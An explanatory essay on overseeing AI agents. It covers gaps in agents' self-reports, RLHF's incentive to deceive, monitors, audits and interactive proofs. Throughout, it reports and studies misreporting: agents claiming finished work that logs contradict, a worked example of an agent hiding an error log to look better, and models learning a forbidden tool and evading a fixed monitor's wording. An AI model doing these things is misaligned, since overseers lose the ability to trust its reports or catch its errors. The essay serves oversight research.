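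A model may also behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation, taking risks that it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real. This could help explain the attacks during Anthropic's misconfigured tests. An overseer therefore can't assume that a worker always behaves best when observed.

If a check covers every action in every session, the agent has no unwatched sessions in which it could behave differently. But it could still learn which actions the check tends to miss, and no block would alert anyone when it used them.

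## Whether findings about therapists apply to AI systems

A trainee therapist who doesn't mention a client's remark and a coding agent that doesn't mention a skipped test leave their overseers equally uninformed. That doesn't make research on trainees good evidence about AI systems, since the omissions may have different causes and call for different remedies. The argument for applying the findings has four premises and a conclusion:

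1. Overseers who rely on a worker's account miss what it omits.
2. Omissions cluster around mistakes.
3. Overseers of long AI sessions rely on accounts and excerpts.
4. AI systems have causes of omission comparable to those of therapists.
5. Therefore, oversight of AI systems should not rest on their accounts alone.

### How much an account leaves out

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because an overseer who has only the account might guess at an event it omits but can't learn of it. It is more useful to ask how much information she misses.

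Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much agents' reports left out on 37 software problems. They paused each session at four checkpoints and wrote questions about the work so far, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did. An AI reader answered the questions once from the agent's reports and once from the full record. It scored 52.0 percent with the reports and 92.7 percent with the record.

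The gap was nearly as large when the work succeeded. In the 30 sessions that ended with a confirmed fix, the final scores were 57 and 92 percent, although the agents had just assessed the remaining risks. In one session, the agent realised, but did not explain in its reports, that on some websites changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other device instead of logging her out.

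Many of the questions covered details that no supervisor needs. But two AI models independently picked out the questions that mattered for supervision, and the gap was still 36 points on the questions both had picked. The readers were also AI models, and a person would probably get less from a long record.

Two human annotators judged that 55 to 59 percent of the missing information concerned things the reports mentioned in too little detail, rather than things they left out entirely. Merely mentioning an omitted detail did not help readers, but adding the evidence raised their scores by 19 points. Similarly, a therapist's supervisor who hears only that a client "talked about his dog" has little reason to think of suicide.

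### Whether omissions cluster around mistakes

Premise 2 is only partly true of therapists. In the surveys, therapists withheld some clinical mistakes, but they withheld complaints about their supervisors more often. They at least partly disclosed most of the mistakes they recognised.

Omissions in coding agents' reports hardly cluster around mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions when a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Such changes are only a rough sign of mistakes, because developers also revise good code. But if reports leave out most actions either way, an overseer can't treat an omission as a sign that the action went wrong.

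False claims cluster much more. Wang and colleagues compared agents' final reports with the records of their work and found nine that the records contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, so an overseer should devote most of her checking to claims of success. With only 21 reports, though, as many as 13 percent of such admissions could be wrong.

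*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in tasks that required agents to read a set of files. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. In the misleading runs, agents were also more likely to miss defects the researchers planted.

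Agents may also describe what they planned instead of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 28 percent of their planned steps on average, and that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The correlation was 0.55, but some of it comes from how the drift was measured. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, everything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the measure can't show any drift towards the plan. With that caveat, the finding resembles what Marino and colleagues suspected of family therapists, who seemed to rate partly what they had intended to do.

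A report that leaves out most actions, good and bad alike, will probably leave out most of the mistakes too, so the conclusion doesn't depend on clustering.

### What overseers look at

Premise 3 describes most users well. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites research in which developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and more often reviewed the work afterwards. *HANSEL* (2026), which is about web-browsing agents, calls a written summary the most common way to explain an agent's reasoning. Such a summary might describe how the agent found a product that met every requirement, when it had set the wrong filters and missed a better match. The user could discover this only by checking what the agent did.

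In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described setting limits for the agent in advance and following its work as it happened, as well as reviewing the result.

Looking at the record doesn't always help. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who could see an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

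The premise fits AI companies less well, because some of them have monitors that read nearly every internal session in full. The staff who review flagged sessions still depend on what the monitors and filters select.

Later agents can depend on reports too. Yang and colleagues point out that when work continues in a new session, an agent without the earlier context relies on records of what was done. A therapist who leaves something out at supervision can still remember it when she next sees the client, but the next agent may never learn what was left out of the records.

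### Why AI systems leave things out

Therapists leave things out of their self-reports because they choose to withhold them, think them too minor to mention or never notice them. AI systems can omit things for similar reasons, but probably in different proportions.

Xu and colleagues also copied each session at its checkpoints and put their questions to the agent in the copy. The agents scored 93.6 percent, so when asked, they could supply most of what their reports lacked. The test can't measure problems that left no trace in the session's record, because the questions came from that record. Nobody has a comparable figure for therapists. OpenAI's work on confessions suggests that AI systems, too, omit some mistakes because they fail to recognise them.

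Incentives matter for both therapists and AI systems. Trainee therapists often withhold things to make a good impression on the person who assesses them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether a model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. An early version of the model broke an explicit promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. After more reinforcement learning, the difference between the two conditions was much larger, and the model broke its promise only 9 percent of the time when it expected a reward for honesty.

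None of this shows that an agent feels embarrassed, dislikes its overseer or wants to avoid talking about grief, as some trainees do, so the remedies may differ. Trainees tend to disclose more to a supervisor they trust, but a developer who wants fuller reports from an agent should probably start with what the training rewards.

The evidence from AI systems is enough to support the conclusion in step 5 without any research on therapists. That research is more useful for suggesting what to test next. For example, trainees reported more omissions when researchers gave them a list of topics, so a developer could compare what an AI system reports in response to an open request with what it reports in response to a list of specific questions.

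### What is easier with an AI system

Researchers who study therapy sessions usually have to arrange for a recording. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) used language models to rate therapists' fidelity, after obtaining consent, transcribing the audio on local computers and removing identifying details. A coding agent's software normally keeps a transcript anyway, which an overseer can search in seconds.

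She can also have another model check the agent's report against it. Yang and colleagues built a detector for false and unsupported claims using GPT-6 Astra, and tested it on 419 real reports. Its average F1 score for faithful and unfaithful reports was 93 percent, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. The detector looks for kinds of error that the researchers had found in the same collection of sessions, so it may do less well on other sessions.

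When a supervisor asks a trainee therapist whether she explored a client's remark about a dog, the question may change what the trainee says and does next. An overseer of an AI agent can avoid this by questioning a copy while the original continues unaffected. The overseer can also rerun some sessions under changed conditions, and developers can train models to report more honestly.

These advantages depend on which record she has. In the study by Xu and colleagues, a reader with everything shown on the user's screen scored 73.6 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for reports and 92.7 percent for the full record. A user who scrolls back through the whole session may therefore still not have a complete transcript.

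### One flaw in many sessions

A therapist's bad habit affects her own clients, perhaps 30 at a time. A model's bad habit can appear wherever people use it.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of Grow Therapy, a US company, use between therapy sessions. The coach has held 352,649 conversations. Clinicians who reviewed some of them found that it tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people, when it should have helped the client consider their own part. The same tendency could have affected any client who brought up such a conflict.

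A flaw is also easier to find when one model repeats it across conversations. A random sample of 300 conversations will very probably include a flaw that appears in 1 percent of all conversations, while 300 sessions sampled from thousands of therapists would reveal little about any one therapist. A developer can also correct a model for everyone at once, though a careless correction would spread just as widely. Grow Therapy's reviewers noticed that its safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the threshold for all users.

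The risk is greatest when the monitor has the same flaw as the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a Claude model to judge whether logs supported agents' claims, and most of the sessions came from Claude Code. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 66 supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted only 36. A shared flaw is only one possible explanation, but an overseer can't correct such leniency by having the same model read more sessions.

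### Training on what the overseer sees

A supervisor's reactions may shape a trainee over a few dozen meetings. Developers can train a model on a vast number of judgements, so the model has far more opportunity to adapt to what its evaluators can and can't see.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple form of RLHF, people choose the better of two examples of a system's work. Software infers from their choices how much they value different outcomes, and training then steers the system towards the outcomes with the highest inferred value.

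If evaluators see only part of the work, they have to guess the rest. Training then favours whatever looks best to them, which may not be what is best. For any way of behaving, the two are related as follows:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong, each in comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

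- **Deceptive inflation:** the system makes evaluators overestimate its work more, and so looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the system makes evaluators underestimate its work less, but does less valuable work as a result.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If she spends the full hour describing it, her adviser learns more about what she did, but they have no time left to plan.

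Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects behaviour that isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best to evaluators, the selected behaviour must show at least one of these faults. The selected behaviour has a lower true value than the best behaviour but a higher apparent value, so evaluators must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the evaluator.

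### An agent that hides an error log

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics card driver and then a second package, and evaluators see only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing the package earns another 10. A failed attempt at the package loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more. The driver always installs correctly, but the package fails half the time.

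An honest agent leaves error messages in the log, while another agent redirects them so that they never appear. If the second agent installs a driver and a later installation fails, evaluators see only that the driver was installed. Suppose they think the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, worth 1 point, or to have hidden a failure, worth −5. They would then value this log at −2 on average.

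| | Value if the package installs | True value if it fails | Apparent value if it fails | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Agent that hides errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The agent that hides errors does worse work but earns a higher rating, so training favours it. This is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimate is 1.5 points. Lang and colleagues ran a small simulation with these numbers, and the trained agent learned to hide the error.

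The evaluators in this example are already suspicious. With these values, hiding errors is advantageous unless they put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six (about 83 percent).

But greater suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the package installs only one time in ten. The agent should stop after installing the driver and collect 1 point, since trying the package is worth −2.5 on average. If evaluators are 90 percent sure that a short log conceals a failure, they will value that log at −4.4. The agent will look better to them if it openly attempts the installation, even though it will probably fail.

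Evaluators who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would rate it correctly on average. Real evaluators lack that knowledge and don't calculate averages as the model assumes. The theorem shows what training on a partial view rewards, but not how much of the rewarded behavior a real system will exhibit. The proof in *The Oversight Gap* concerns a different problem, violations that no reader of a transcript could detect.

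Developers could try to correct for what evaluators don't see. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulations by giving the training software the evaluators' beliefs about the hidden events. In three of them, the agent learned the best behaviour. In the fourth, the example with the hidden error, it still hid the error because the evaluators' choices did not contain enough information to determine what they valued. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further, but its guarantee does not hold if the software's model of evaluators leaves out their actual beliefs.

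### Evidence from trained models

Experiments with language models show similar effects. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training made wrong answers more convincing, and human evaluators' error rate on a question-answering task rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent.

*RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which evaluators approve of advice because they wrongly predict how it will turn out. It proposes showing them simulated consequences before they give feedback. This could help evaluators catch an error that shows up later, such as a missing package, if the simulation includes the error.

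Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They trained three small language models on several tasks. In one, the models answered questions and had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. Before training, the models almost never used the tool. After training that rewarded only the outcome, they used it nearly every time. But the same training did not consistently make the models more deceptive in a role-playing task.

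A fixed monitor often didn't solve the problem, because the models found wordings that got past it. Li and colleagues then gave the monitor the full transcript and kept training it alongside the agent. Use of the forbidden tool fell to about zero, even when the monitor was a smaller model than the agent.

This is encouraging, but all three agents were small models, and it is still unknown whether a monitor would be effective against much more capable ones.

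### No direct comparison yet

Researchers could test directly whether findings about therapists apply to AI systems by having trainee therapists and an AI system hold text conversations with actors who mention the same warning signs. The trainees and the AI would then write reports for supervisors who don't know who wrote each one. Researchers could compare how many signs each set of reports left out, and whether the same follow-up questions brought out the missing ones.

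We know of no study that tests whether supervisors miss similar things when overseeing therapists and AI systems. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) explicitly compare the two in *Alignment Plausibility*. They argue that AI systems used for mental health need continuing outside oversight, much as even the most capable clinicians need supervision, because problems such as growing dependence can develop over months without any single dangerous reply. But they argue by analogy and don't test what supervisors miss in either case.

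*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), which studies doctors overseeing an AI system, distinguishes oversight that protects the quality of care from supervision that also helps trainee doctors develop. The trial of video and verbal report suggests that a trainee therapist can learn from a supervisor's advice even if her account of the session was incomplete. An AI model usually retains nothing from one session to the next unless someone saves the advice or uses it in training, so this benefit of supervision may not extend to AI systems.

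## Combining the three forms of oversight in one long session

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, each 200 turns long, and its reviewers have time to read 4,000 turns. That is the equivalent of 20 whole sessions, or 2 percent of the day's work. The company can also ask agents to report on their work, run a monitor over the transcripts and check actions before they take effect. The best combination depends on what goes wrong. Consider five kinds of failure:

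- Known error: the agent skips some of the tests that the user asked for, and knows it.
- Unrecognised error: the agent reads 3/4 as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March, and files hundreds of records under the wrong date.
- Irreversible action: the agent emails an unfinished notice to every customer.
- Gradual drift: the user wanted only a repair to the login page, but over 150 turns the agent rewrites much of the website, one small change at a time.
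- Missing fact: the agent changes a database without knowing that it is live. The user knows, but nothing in the transcript shows it.

Suppose each of these happens in 10 different sessions a day, so that 50 of the 1,000 sessions contain a failure.

### What each form of oversight catches

All the percentages in this table are invented. They show the chance that each form of oversight catches each failure.

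| Form of oversight | Known error | Unrecognised error | Irreversible action | Gradual drift | Missing fact | Caught per day, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reads the agent's closing summary | 30% | 0% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| User reads the agent's answers to a list of specific questions | 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 40% | 22.5 |
| Reviewers read 20 random sessions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0.8 |
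| Monitor reads every session, reviewers read parts of 100 flagged ones | 60% | 40% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 19 |
| Software checks each action before it runs | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 8.5 |

Reading random sessions catches the least because reviewers never open the other 980. With a monitor, they read 30 turns from each of 100 flagged sessions, which leaves them 1,000 turns for other work. Only the live check stops the email before it goes out, but it misses the other failures because each action looks harmless on its own.

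The reviewers and the monitor can't catch the missing fact because it isn't in the transcript. But if the agent's self-report lists every database it changed, the user will notice the problem.

How much a monitor catches also depends on how many sessions it may flag. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, one system caught 26 percent of cases with a review budget of 1 percent, 44 percent with a budget of 5 or 10 percent, and 69 percent with a budget of 20 percent.

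### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose the company combines the specific questions, the monitor and the live check. Agents leave 25 percent of known errors out of their answers, and the monitor and reviewers miss 40 percent. If these misses are independent, the miss rates multiply, so both checks miss 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 percent, of these errors.

Independence means the monitor catches errors that agents leave out as often as errors they report, which may not be true. An agent that labels a partial test run as complete could fool both the user and the monitor. If the monitor misses every error that agents leave out, the combined miss rate is 25 percent, no better than with the questions alone.

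Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between, where r is the correlation between the two checks' misses:

share missed by both = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With r = 0.3, the two checks together miss 16 percent of known errors. The next table applies the two extremes to all three checks.

| Failure | Missed per day if misses are independent | Missed per day if misses overlap as much as possible |
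|---|---|---|
| Known error | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Unrecognised error | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Irreversible action | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Gradual drift | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Missing fact | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| All five | 18.1 | 23.0 |

Overlap between the three checks' misses makes the biggest difference where the company looks best protected. About one irreversible action a week gets past all three checks if their misses are independent, but more than ten do if the misses overlap completely. Overlap makes no difference for the missing fact because only the user can catch it, so adding more monitors wouldn't help.

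### Why checks miss the same failures

Some failures are hard to see, so multiplying two monitors' overall miss rates can understate how often both miss. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of easy cases and 90 percent of hard ones, and one case in five is hard. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 17 percent of all cases. Each misses 26 percent overall, so multiplying the overall rates would give only 7 percent.

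*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar effect among copies of a language model that observed a teammate in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to read than others, which was enough to make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if the copies erred independently.

When buying a second monitor, the company may gain more from greater accuracy than from a different developer. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer, but also when they are more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models from five families, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second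 method of reading the internal activity, pairing across families raised that share slightly.

Adding a different method of checking may help more than repeating the same one. *Theoria* (2026) compared three methods of verifying informal reasoning. There were 15 problems on which at least one method made an error, but all three made errors on only two of them. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to combine a self-report, a monitor and a live check, which use different information, before adding a second monitor of the same kind.

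The company can find some shared errors without human review. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. The company could ask its monitors, in separate queries, whether the agent ran every test and whether it skipped any. But monitors that are consistently wrong would pass this check. In the experiments, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers.

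### Auditing sessions that nobody flagged

The reviewers' remaining 1,000 turns are enough for five whole sessions a day. The company should pick these at random from the 900 sessions that the monitor did not flag, because flagged sessions can't show what the monitor missed.

In the example, 40 sessions a day contain a failure that is visible in the transcript. The monitor leads reviewers to 19 of them. If reviewers recognise every failure in the sessions they open, the other 21 are among the 900 unflagged sessions, a rate of 2.3 percent. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general relation:

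failure rate among unreviewed sessions = overall failure rate × (1 − share caught) / (1 − share reviewed)

The company doesn't know the overall rate, so it has to estimate it from its audits. In 60 days, reviewers would read 300 unflagged sessions and find about seven failures. That suggests 21 missed failures a day, but with so few cases, the 95 percent interval is roughly 9 to 43. The company would know only that its monitor catches between 30 and 70 percent of visible failures.

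A monitor can miss a large share of failures even when very few unflagged sessions contain one. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives an example in which 1 percent of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the system missed relevant items amounting to at most 0.5 percent of all items. The audit guarantees only that the system finds at least half of the relevant items.

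Early audits can also show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by an AI model. The audit found 62 misses and 8 false alarms, which was a reason to audit more of the unflagged records. With an extra labelling rule, there were 28 misses and 12 false alarms, and the next audits were to cover both flagged and unflagged records.

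The company might prefer to choose what to audit by risk. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a method that limits the share of errors that go undetected, provided that auditing never increases later errors. Feedback from audits should usually reduce them, but if the company trains its agents on that feedback, they could learn to hide what auditors look for.

### Auditing the agents' own reports

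Audits can also measure how honest self-reports are. A reviewer reads the transcript and lists any failures before she opens the agent's answers, so that they don't influence her reading. She then records whether the agent disclosed each failure, mentioned it too vaguely to be useful, left it out or denied it. To find out whether the agent had recognised an error, she can look at its reasoning or question a copy of it.

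The 900 unflagged sessions contain about four known errors a day, so 300 audits would find only one or two. The flagged sessions contain about six a day, or 360 in 60 days. That is enough for a good estimate, but only for errors the monitor catches, and agents may be more open about obvious errors. The company can also create sessions in which it knows the truth, such as by making the test software fail halfway through, but agents may recognise these as tests.

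Comparing the agents' reports with the monitor's findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors appear in neither. Suppose that in ten days agents disclose 75 errors they knew about, the monitor finds 60 such errors, and 45 are on both lists. The agents disclosed three quarters of the errors that the monitor found. If they disclosed the same share of all the errors they knew about, there were 100, and 10 are on neither list. But if agents are more likely to disclose errors that the monitor also catches, the true total is higher. Gorbett and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind fail when models share errors.

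### The Oversight Game

The agent can also help the company decide what to check. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model a session in which, at every step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask and a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
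| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can change the outcome only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily when people can't supervise every step.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that prefers to act without asking does the person no harm. The agent's and the person's interests must be linked through a shared quantity, called the potential. Whenever either of them changes strategy, that player's own value must change by exactly as much as the potential does. If the agent switches from asking to acting in some situation, then:

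change in the agent's value = change in the potential

change in the person's value = change in the potential + change in the person's separate interests

If the switch benefits the agent, the potential must have risen. The theorem also assumes that the person's separate interests don't suffer when the agent asks less often. So neither term in the second line can be negative, and the switch can't harm the person.

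A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and a small one for each question and each check. The theorem is then trivial, since anything that benefits one benefits the other equally. Overman and Bayati also prove that if some pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action, one such pair does so with the least oversight. Under that pair, neither the agent nor the person can reduce oversight on their own without risking an unsafe action.

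They tested the idea on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with one language model as the agent and another playing the person. After training, the agent asked in 99.4 percent of risky situations and only 3.9 percent of safe ones. Each task had only two or three decision points. In a 200-turn session, asking on 3.9 percent of safe turns would mean about eight unnecessary questions, or nearly 8,000 a day across the company. The company's reviewers can read only 4,000 turns, and people who get many permission requests tend to approve them without much attention.

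Long sessions also weaken the guarantee when the rewards don't match exactly. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the person's value by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's value. With γ = 0.995, which means looking about 200 turns ahead, the limit is 800κ. Even a small private incentive on each turn could therefore allow a large loss.

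The shared reward also requires a list of unsafe actions for each situation. The company could list mass emails, but in gradual drift no single change is unsafe. An agent also won't ask about an error it doesn't recognise. Asking could help with the missing fact, though, because an agent that asks before it changes any database gives the user a chance to say that the database is live.

### Claims that a few checks can test

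The company could also require agents to present their work so that a false claim would probably fail a few random checks. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions it. With high probability, the verifier should accept a true claim and should reject a false one however the prover behaves.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, design interactive proofs with a single prover, whereas debate needs two and assumes that one is truthful. They consider results that depend on many separate judgements, such as a person's verdict on each passage of a contract. In one version, the procedure works like this:

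1. The agent works out every judgement and sends a short digital fingerprint of the whole list, so that it can't change an entry later.
2. It proves that this list leads to the result it claims.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the agent reveals them.
4. The verifier compares them with the real source, such as the person's own verdict, and rejects the claim if any entry is wrong.

Checking a random sample of the judgements works if the result would stay the same even when a small share of them is wrong. If a result stays the same with errors in up to 10 percent of the judgements, it can be false only if more than 10 percent are wrong. Twenty random checks would then miss all of those errors with probability at most 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million.

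A claim that most of an agent's changes follow the company's style guide could be robust, but a claim that the agent never emailed customers is not, because one false entry among 200 can reverse it. The verifier would have to check all 200. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for essentially this reason, no such procedure can work for every computation.

The verifier also needs a precise description of how the judgements lead to the result. An open-ended session has none, because the agent decides what to do as it goes. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle such tasks and which realistic tasks are robust.

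### Rewinding the agent

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a saved copy of the model. The verifier asks about one entry, restores the model to its earlier state and asks about another. The model doesn't remember the previous question, so it can't tailor its answers to the pattern of questions.

They tested this with a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The prover claimed that most of 67 million such guesses favoured a particular digit. The verifier needed only about 80 checks, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false claim. But the researchers had selected images with robust results, and they acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about 80 guesses.

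Rewinding fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. A coding agent writes files, sends messages and hands tasks to other agents. The company would have to restore all of these too, which is impossible once a message has reached someone outside.

### When a person does the checking

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for the mistakes people make when they check. In its example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If there are J requirements and she carries out each check correctly with probability c, a schedule with a conflict passes a check with probability at most 1 − c/J.

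With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, she would need 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent. If she has time for only 20, a schedule with one conflict could still have an 83 percent chance of passing them all. Her mistakes can also make her reject a good schedule. Even if the AI system answers perfectly, the theory guarantees only a 12 percent chance that a good schedule passes 20 checks.

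Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model questioned another without prescribed checks. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 percent of another model's wrong initial answers unchanged and 67 percent of its correct ones. On a harder set, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and only 25 percent of the correct ones. An overseer therefore can't assume that an answer is right because another model accepted it after questioning.

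The guarantees require a fixed claim that is definitely true or false, and a known chance that each check exposes a false claim. Parts of a long session can meet these conditions. For example, if an agent claims that all 340 tests pass, the company can rerun 20 at random, though it would probably miss a single failing test. Nobody has a complete list of what the user wanted, so to catch gradual drift the company still needs someone to read the original request and follow the session to the end.
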